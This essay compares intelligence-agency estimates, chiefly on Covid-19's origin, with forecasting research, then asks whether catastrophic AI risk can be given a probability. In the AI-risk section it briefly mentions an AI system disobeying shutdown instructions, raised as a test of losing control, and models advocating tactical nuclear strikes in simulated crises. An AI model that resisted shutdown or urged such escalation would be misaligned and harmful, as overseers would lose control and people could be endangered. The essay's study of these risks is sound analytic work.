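The agencies handled one disputed piece of evidence well. Several of the institute's researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019, which supporters of a laboratory origin considered important. The agencies judged that the illnesses favoured neither explanation, because many diseases could have caused the symptoms and some of the symptoms did not fit Covid-19. Analysts in 2002 had reasoned less carefully about Iraq's front companies.

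Agreement between agencies was also hard to interpret. The FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin "for different reasons", but the 2023 report did not give those reasons, and ProPublica noted that it lacked specifics on how any agency had reached its conclusion. The two agencies' combined case is stronger than either's alone if they had separate evidence and each accepted the other's, but their agreement adds much less if each examined the other's evidence and found it weak.

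The answer may also depend on how analysts divide up the possibilities. In May 2020 the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that the Wuhan institute had met all the conditions for accidentally releasing a modified coronavirus. Its analysts gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: the escape of a modified virus, the escape of a natural one, and natural emergence. If they meant equal probability, they put the chance of a laboratory origin at two in three, though they favoured no single scenario. Erdman testified that none of the agencies' joint papers in 2020 included the report, and that it appeared the next year only in a classified annex. The public could not read the report until June 2026, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*.

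### What "low confidence" meant

In a January 2025 statement quoted by CBS News, the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. Low confidence meant that the evidence was poor, and the agency added that both origins remained plausible. It gave no probability, so "more likely" could mean 51 percent or 80 percent.

The wording of the agencies' judgments could easily confuse readers. The 2021 summary broke Directive 203's rule against mixing confidence and likelihood in one sentence by reporting that most agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered".

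The CIA's view may have changed very little. According to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, William Burns, the agency's director under Biden, asked his analysts in the administration's last weeks to make a clear determination, and their conclusion was not based on new intelligence. An analyst who thinks the odds are even but has to choose may settle on 55 percent, which looks to the public like a reversal.

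John Ratcliffe, President Trump's CIA director, released the judgment two days after taking office. Many news reports gave the confidence level prominently, and Fortune (2025) put it in the first sentence. But a Daily Mail headline announced that the CIA now said Covid "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory, which the fact-checkers at Science Feedback called a misrepresentation. Ratcliffe said that intelligence, science and common sense all pointed to a leak (Israel Hayom, 2025). The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19".

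Headlines could also mislead in the other direction. Rappler's headline *No direct evidence COVID started in Wuhan lab* described the 2023 report accurately, but it omitted that two agencies thought a laboratory origin more likely and that direct evidence of an infected animal was missing too.

ODNI eventually contradicted the agencies' joint judgment in public. On 16 June 2026 ODNI (2026) sent U.S. Right to Know the memo showing that the agencies were still divided. Two days later the Director, Tulsi Gabbard, released other records under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. ODNI's release treats a laboratory origin as fact and accuses Anthony Fauci, who had led the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating the agencies' assessments. U.S. Right to Know found that the records showed a more limited role for Fauci. Officials had circulated scientific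 material associated with him and received briefings from him, but they had decided against asking him to review the 2021 assessment because of his apparent conflict of interest.

### The scientific route

The main scientific case for an animal origin concerns the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan. In *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan Was the Early Epicenter of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Michael Worobey, Joshua Levy and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Positive samples from the market came disproportionately from the part where traders sold live mammals.

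Jonathan Pekar, Andrew Magee and colleagues concluded in *The Molecular Epidemiology of Multiple Zoonotic Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) that the virus had probably passed from animals to people at least twice, which would be an odd coincidence if it had escaped from a laboratory. Two early lineages of the virus differ at two positions in the genome. In the researchers' simulations, epidemics that grew from a single infection rarely produced the observed pattern. They later corrected errors in their code, which weakened the statistical support considerably, but they kept the conclusion.

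Critics think the map may reflect where doctors looked for cases. Health officials first noticed the disease among people linked to the market and may have searched harder nearby. Dietrich Stoyan and Sung Nok Chiu also disputed the mapping statistics in *Statistics Did Not Prove That the Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market Was the Early Epicentre of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). Even if the first large cluster was at the market, an infected person could have brought the virus there.

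The market samples do not settle this. Chinese researchers tested 457 samples from animals there and found no virus, but traders had removed the live mammals of most interest before the sampling began. Alexander Crits-Christoph, Levy and colleagues (2024) found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, at a stall where samples tested positive for it. Jesse Bloom (2023) had found in the same data that the amount of virus correlated most strongly with material from fish, which cannot have been infected. He thought the samples were collected too late to reveal the source, since infected people had already spread the virus around the market.

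The World Health Organization (WHO) asked a panel of 27 scientists to weigh the evidence on the origin of Covid-19. In June 2025 the panel concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. The panel could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the necessary information about the Wuhan laboratories. China had also withheld hundreds of viral genetic sequences taken from early patients and details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets.

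The panel was not unanimous. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, told reporters that one member had resigned that week and three others had asked for their names to be removed from the report. A missing name shows that someone disagreed, but not about what. The panel had recorded dissent better in its preliminary report of 2022, where a note named three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, who opposed further study of a laboratory origin because they saw no new evidence for it. Readers could judge that reason and consider whether the member from China was free to take another view.

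### What each could do that the other could not

The agencies reported within their 90 days, while the WHO panel took more than three and a half years from its creation to its main report. A government deciding in 2021 whether to tighten laboratory safety rules or restrict the wildlife trade could use the agencies' work. Because both origins were plausible, it had reason to do both, even without knowing which origin was more likely.

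Only the agencies could read both secret reporting and the scientific papers, but this advantage may have been smaller than it sounds. A laboratory accident might leave records or witnesses for a spy to find. But if an animal infected a market trader who never knew it, nobody would know what had happened, and only scientists testing animals or stored blood could work out part of it.

The scientists' reasoning was far easier to check than the agencies'. Bloom could reanalyse the market data, and outsiders could find the errors in Pekar's code, but nobody outside the government can check the reasoning behind the FBI's moderate confidence. Political pressure is also harder to rule out when the reasoning is secret. According to Rational Ground's *646 Covid FOIA Receipts*, from the same partisan site as Hart's article, Erdman testified that the CIA abandoned a judgment favouring a laboratory origin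 between 12 and 17 August 2021, days before the assessment came out, and that he found no record of why. He also acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up.

The scientific papers and the agencies' judgments were not independent. The same site quotes an official who wrote during the 2021 review that Fauci had recommended consulting several scientists who had all co-authored the same paper. Another official objected to taking such advice from a policymaker. Consulting experts was sensible, but a reader who counts the papers and the judgments as separate support for an animal origin may be counting some of the same arguments twice, as readers did with Curveball's story about Iraq.

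Both groups revised their views. In 2021 an earlier WHO team, working with Chinese scientists, called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", and the later panel did not repeat this. The agencies said in 2021 what would change their minds, such as proof that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak, or information linking the earliest cases to a particular place or job. But they did little to look for it. In a memo of October 2023, which Hart quotes, the Council listed the main gaps in the intelligence and wrote beside the first two, "No specific action planned." In January 2025 the agencies were planning an independent study by outside experts, but there is no public sign that it took place. As of late November 2026, ODNI maintains that it cannot release more of the records. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026)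 reports that a retired CIA officer disputes this.

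## How accurate are estimates, and how often are the dissenters right?

Nobody can yet tell which agencies were right about Covid-19, and even a firm answer would be only one result. Judging a forecasting method requires comparing hundreds of forecasts with what happened. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't do this, so they don't know how accurate they are or in which direction they tend to err. The US agencies have published no such comparison for National Intelligence Estimates. The nearest substitutes are a Canadian study, a study of American reports and several forecasting tournaments.

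### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. They write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast probability, and square the result. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better.

Suppose four analysts each forecast the same ten events. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the last five.

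| Analyst | First five events | Last five events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Carla | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| David | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Anna is well calibrated, meaning events she calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. She also discriminates well, because she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Ben and Carla discriminate just as well, but Ben is underconfident and Carla is overconfident. David gives every event a 50 percent chance. He is perfectly calibrated, since half the events happened, but his forecasts are useless because they don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

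The Brier score can be split into these parts. It starts from the score for always quoting the overall frequency, which is David's 0.25, then subtracts for good discrimination and adds for poor calibration. Ben's score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20. The 0.09 is the squared gap between how often events happened in each group (80 or 20 percent) and the overall 50 percent. The 0.04 is the squared gap between Ben's forecast of 60 percent and the 80 percent of those events that happened. A reader who knows Ben's record can correct his forecasts by treating his 60 percent as 80, but no correction would help with David's, because he gives the same forecast every time.

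### The Canadian record

David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) examines reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts put numbers from 0 to 10 on their forecasts in internal drafts and removed the numbers from the finished reports. Two outside experts then determined what had happened. They agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both checked.

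The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts with no numerical probability or no clear outcome, and a few others, which left 1,514. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of these. Their Brier score was 0.074, against 0.240 for someone who always gave the overall frequency as the forecast. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

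The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Like Ben, they could tell likely events from unlikely ones better than their numbers implied, and they were most underconfident when forecasts were difficult or important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found they could reduce the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5 by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 7.5 out of 10 to 9. The same rule also changed 9 to 10 and 1 to 0. That may improve an average score, but it would be dangerous to treat a small chance of disaster as no chance. Mandel and Barnes also warned other organisations not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

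Analysts may learn to be cautious from being blamed for mistakes. Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argued in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that analysts are trained to watch for overconfidence but taught almost nothing about underconfidence. The overconfident Iraq estimate may therefore be a poor guide to how analysts usually err. If they respond to it by hedging everything, they will give policymakers less information.

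Some of the Canadian forecasts were probably easy. In one, an analyst gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Such wars are rare, so always predicting that nothing dramatic will happen would work well on questions like this. Mandel and Barnes still found good discrimination on the forecasts that experts had rated harder. They later examined 3,622 forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converting words such as "likely" into numbers where they could. The forecasts were again accurate but underconfident, and key judgments were no less accurate than the rest.

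The analysts also chose what to forecast and how to word it. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts in the first study had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was imprecise. Other forecasts used words such as "might" that were too vague to convert into numbers. The score barely worsened when Mandel and Barnes treated these vague forecasts as 50 percent. They had no other forecasts of the same events for comparison. In Tetlock's earlier research, the best political experts' forecasts explained about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, against 76 percent for the Canadians' forecasts. The two groups answered different questions, so this does not show that the Canadians were better forecasters.

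### American reports against a market

In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner published a comparison of American intelligence reports and a prediction market on the same questions. People in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The agencies' market ran on a classified network and used points instead of money.

Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 multi-agency reports and turned them into questions with definite answers. The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. When outcomes were scored as 0 or 100, a prediction market's probabilities were off by about 30 points on average and the analysts' estimates by about 42. The market's traders had access to later news, but the market's lead was no bigger when the delay between report and market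 forecast was longer, and it remained when the analysts took current events into account.

In a published critique of the comparison, Mandel doubted that the readers could put aside their own forecasts, which they had given just before estimating what the reports implied. Their forecasts and their estimates were strongly correlated, and the better forecasters also read the reports more accurately. He found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. He concluded that the comparison could neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for prediction markets.

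I would add a problem with the questions to Mandel's criticism.

Stastny and Lehner had to make the reports' loose wording precise. In an invented example, they turned a warning about widespread violence into a question about whether two groups would kill at least 100 people within one week. An event that narrow is less likely than the one in the report, which may help explain why only 8 of the 24 events that readers judged 60 to 80 percent likely happened.

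These objections don't undermine the finding that analysts' readings of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered. Nobody can properly score a forecast if one careful reader takes it to mean 20 percent and another takes it to mean 70 percent.

Public prediction markets pay real money, so an official who bet on a secret operation could profit from it. The bet could also reveal the operation by moving the price. Section 615 of S. 4615, the Senate intelligence bill, would bar intelligence employees and contractors from taking part in prediction markets on matters they know about from nonpublic information. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's summary, the ban would also cover former staff who hold a clearance, and would last for two years after they leave. The summary does not mention internal markets that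 pay only points.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) describes how five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, most of them about world events between a month and a year ahead. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online. It combined their forecasts and moved the result closer to 0 or 100 percent, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts.

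Each year the team picked the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and had them work together. About 70 percent kept that status the next year, so their success was not mainly luck. An hour of training in probability improved accuracy in all four years. Unlike the Canadian analysts, the volunteers were slightly overconfident on average.

Tetlock said his project had beaten a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information by 25 or 30 percent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* rejects the common claim that this proves superforecasters are better than intelligence analysts, since part of the gap came from the way the project combined its forecasts. The agencies could adopt that method without replacing their analysts.

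AI systems have recently matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters on this type of question. In 2025 the best AI model on ForecastBench, a public test, had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human predictions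 in autumn 2026.

Direct contests between AI systems and human forecasters have had similar results. An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In another contest that summer, ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, and four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap between the teams was small enough to be chance, whereas the professionals had won clearly in the second quarter of 2025.

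An agency could therefore get a cheap second opinion from an AI system on any key judgment with a clear outcome and a near deadline. Policymakers often ask harder, conditional questions, such as whether sanctions would make a foreign government more likely to negotiate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Nobody has yet shown how much they have improved since.

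### When dissenters were right, and when they were wrong

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often dissenting agencies turn out to be right. The accuracy studies scored the reports' main judgments, and older dissents rarely came with probabilities, so the evidence on dissents is limited to a handful of famous cases.

The Air Force's 1960 dissent overestimated the Soviet missile force about sevenfold. Later in the decade, the main estimates repeatedly predicted too few Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the Air Force, which thought Moscow wanted to overtake the United States, was closer to the truth. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more of these missiles than the United States. But an agency that always predicts large increases will be right whenever they happen, so the Air Force would have had to predict small increases as well to show that it could tell the difference.

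In September 1962 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because that would not fit its past behaviour. No agency dissented, though the first missiles had already arrived, and a U-2 spy plane photographed them in October. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, had suspected since August that missiles were coming, because he thought the new air defences in Cuba must be there to protect something important. He was on his honeymoon in France when the agencies approved the estimate. He cabled his doubts to his deputy, but they never appeared in the text. Sherman Kent later defended the estimate, arguing that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made a mistake that analysts could not reasonably have predicted. Readers might still have benefited from McCone's argument, which gave a reason to look for missiles.

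The Team B exercise of 1976 was a dissent by outsiders. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let panels of outside experts examine the agencies' intelligence on Soviet forces and write competing assessments. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims. Its organisers chose people because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The panel concluded that the agencies had underestimated a Soviet drive for superiority, partly by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones.

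Many of the panel's specific claims were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had fewer than half that many. It also suggested that the absence of evidence for a new kind of submarine detector might mean that the Soviet navy had already deployed one, which resembles the later reasoning about Iraq's hidden weapons. Pipes maintained that the panel had been right about Soviet aims, which are harder to check than numbers of bombers. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agencies' own estimates since the mid-1970s had also overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its missiles and bombers.

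The 2007 estimate on Iran is harder to judge. Iran was slow to enrich uranium at first, which fits the dissent by the State Department's bureau, which expected Iran not to have enough for a bomb before 2013. But the slow start is also consistent with the other agencies' wider range of dates. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons programme. In 2015 international inspectors concluded that Iran's coordinated effort had ended in 2003 but that some related work had continued until 2009. This gives some support to the doubters but doesn't make the main judgment wrong.

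These cases are weak evidence of how often dissenters are right, because people are more likely to remember dissents that proved correct. If agencies dissented from 100 judgments and were right in 20, official inquiries that examined only the majority's 20 failures would make the dissenters seem right every time. The dissents over Iraq came to public attention through inquiries into such a failure.

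The agencies could do the count themselves. Suppose again that the main text calls an event "very likely" (87.5 percent at the midpoint) and a dissenter calls it "unlikely" (32.5 percent). If the event happens, the text scores 0.02 and the dissent 0.46. If it doesn't, the text scores 0.77 and the dissent 0.11. Several dozen scored dissents would begin to show which agencies deserve more weight, and on which subjects. Even an agency that is right in only one dissent out of five may be worth heeding, because a 20 percent chance that the majority is wrong about missiles in Cuba is a good reason to send a plane to look.

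### Why a good record may not carry over

This evidence comes mainly from questions that resolved within about a year. Kokotajlo notes that the organisers of the intelligence tournament also chose questions with reasonable answers between 10 and 90 percent, so they mostly left out very rare events. He adds that world events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much less so at five, ten or twenty.

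The Brier score is also of little use for rare events. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 percent scores 0.000001. Both are close to the perfect score of zero, although the first forecaster thinks the danger is ten times as great. Researchers would need many comparable cases to tell the two apart. In 300 independent cases, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 5 percent if the first forecaster is right and 74 percent if the second is. An unprecedented event may have no comparable cases, and nobody could wait to collect them for an event that would end civilisation.

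Warnings are also hard to score. Suppose analysts put the chance of an invasion at 70 percent, the threatened country reinforces its border, and no invasion follows. The forecast scores a poor 0.49, though it may have prevented a war. Some intelligence analysts quoted by MITRE, a research organisation, reject scoring partly for this reason and partly because an analyst who waits until she is sure will warn too late. Analysts could partly avoid the scoring problem by forecasting what will happen if the government does nothing, but nobody can check that forecast once the government has acted.

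Skill at short-range questions may still carry over in part to long-range ones. Kokotajlo argues that habits such as starting from how often similar things have happened are useful well beyond world politics, and people who did well on some tournament questions tended to do well on others. When two forecasters disagree about the next thirty years, it is reasonable to trust the one with the better record somewhat more. But if she gives an AI catastrophe a 1 percent chance, her record cannot show whether the figure should have been 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so readers have to judge her estimate mostly by her reasons.

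## Is catastrophic AI risk a question for science or for judgment?

Catastrophic AI risk is partly a question for science. Researchers can test existing AI systems, and better tests will settle some current arguments. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on facts that companies and governments keep to themselves, and on decisions that nobody has made yet. Officials will probably have to act before scientists settle the whole question.

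### Weinberg's trans-scientific questions

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but cannot answer, because no practicable experiment would settle them.

One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that regulators had set, would raise the rate by half a percent. Checking this directly at 95 percent confidence would take about 8 billion mice. So many are needed because chance differences between groups of mice hide a small effect. An effect half as big takes roughly four times as many animals to detect.

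Weinberg's second example is closer to AI risk. Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by listing the failures that could lead to one and combining their probabilities. Their estimate might be one in ten million per reactor per year. Nobody can run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check it, or prove that the list includes every way a reactor could fail.

It is much harder to list the possible failures of AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model these risks. The methods used for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can identify most failures in advance, but general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

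Weinberg also thought that science would never predict a particular person's decisions very well. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do, and he could not have found out by experiment.

He thought scientists should still take part in such disputes, first by answering every part of the question that science can answer and saying honestly where their knowledge ends. For the rest, he favoured hearings at which people with opposing views question each other before a board. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low-level radiation would admit that the question was unresolvable.

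### Dividing up the risk

AI risk can be divided as Weinberg recommended, except that the part outside science splits into secrets and mysteries, as it did in the Iran estimate.

Researchers can find out how current AI systems behave in tests. In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated nuclear crises. Other researchers can repeat the simulations and dispute the design. But the scenarios resembled the two-sided rivalry of about 1958 to 1962, and the result does not show how far leaders in a real crisis would follow an AI system's advice.

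Developers know some things that outsiders can't test. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that evidence about what people use AI models for remains "very minimal". A company that runs a model on its own servers could collect much of this evidence. Jackson and colleagues want "tiered disclosure" of information about risks, and they list how much transparency outsiders need as an unsettled question. The US and Chinese governments also have a reason to hide what their laboratories can do, because both treat leadership in AI as a strategic aim.

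The mysteries include what governments will do about dangerous systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in spring 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists disagreed about how governments would respond to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected an early restriction took the decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a late one thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

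On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as a restriction for the survey's purposes, because the company had already released the models.

A single danger can involve all three. Suppose officials worry that a company will lose control of an AI system. Researchers can test whether its current model disobeys instructions to shut down. The company may know of incidents that it has not reported. Its managers may not know themselves whether they would delay a more capable model after a bad test result, with a competitor close behind.

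### How far apart the forecasters are

The same 2026 survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

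| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts and superforecasters gave closer estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance.

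Medians don't show how much individuals disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasters can also give similar numbers for incompatible reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters explain the rush to build data centres as a financial bubble, while others expect AI agents to earn their developers a great deal of money.

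A 2023 survey asked AI researchers a broader question, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Results also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a Harvard event adapted the question for their audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, probably in large part because worried people chose to attend.

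Close agreement can mislead too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the 2023 question. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But the models were probably trained on much of the same text, including published polls of experts. An official who counted them as 241 independent advisers would repeat the mistake of counting Curveball's story several times.

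Discussion has done little to bring forecasters' estimates closer together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters had incentives to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a final estimate of 3 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The organisers reported that few people had changed their minds. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of participants' estimates as less than one in a million and 37 percent.

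The institute then brought together a group concerned about AI and a group of sceptics, and asked them to find the sources of their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that neither group moved much towards the other. The groups looked for near-term questions whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

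The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate was a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 percent. They may disagree more about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be than about whether AI is dangerous.

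The two groups' reasons differed in ways that more data might not resolve. The concerned group gave weight to cases where a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

### The case against using the probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, think that forecasters are mostly guessing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

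One way to estimate a risk is induction from similar past events. An insurer can predict a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Political forecasters have to use less similar cases, such as comparing a country's possible exit from the euro with failed negotiations or abandoned treaties. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

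The second is deduction from a reliable theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. Physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and how people govern AI, and no theory predicts either well.

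That leaves subjective estimates, in which a forecaster asks readers to trust her judgment. Her record on other questions won't help them much in deciding whether to. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Someone would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

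Narayanan and Kapoor would choose superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust somebody. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress, so this record gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure.

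They also suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

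Their criticism of the numbers is strong, but their advice depends on the same kind of judgment. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and there is no long record of such restrictions to support the claim. One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that a government should ask whether its policies would be good enough if it were. Another pointed out that a forecast is hard to use unless it states what people will do about the danger. The chance that an asteroid ends civilisation, for instance, depends on whether anyone tries to deflect it.

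Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can, in principle, give a probability for a unique event. Citing Friedman and Zeckhauser's account of confidence, they say that the evidence behind forecasts of AI catastrophe is poor and the range of reasonable opinion is wide. An intelligence analyst who agreed with them could still estimate the probability and rate her confidence as low.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, describes a stricter position: nobody can assign a probability to an AI catastrophe, because a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. That standard would also rule out most of what intelligence agencies do, including estimating whether a particular leader will build a bomb.

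### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thinks a single probability describes AI risk poorly, but he wants to add numbers rather than drop them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) begins by separating randomness from ignorance. Someone rolling an ordinary die doesn't know which side will come up because the roll is random, while someone who hasn't seen all the sides of a die is also ignorant of what is on them. Lohn argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

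Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. You could then give three different answers about a star:

- You know that one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, or 17 percent. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Only two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars. The Plausibility of a star is therefore 4/6, or 67 percent.
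- One of the three sides you have seen has a star. If the hidden sides are similar, the probability is 1/3, or 33 percent.

To apply this to AI, an analyst divides her assessment into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against one (N) and ignorance (I), which must add up to 1. Belief is C. Plausibility is 1 − N, or everything the evidence does not rule out. The probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

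The mathematics, known as Dempster-Shafer theory, suits evidence from a source that may be unreliable. If a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses a man of murder, Belief in the man's guilt is 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

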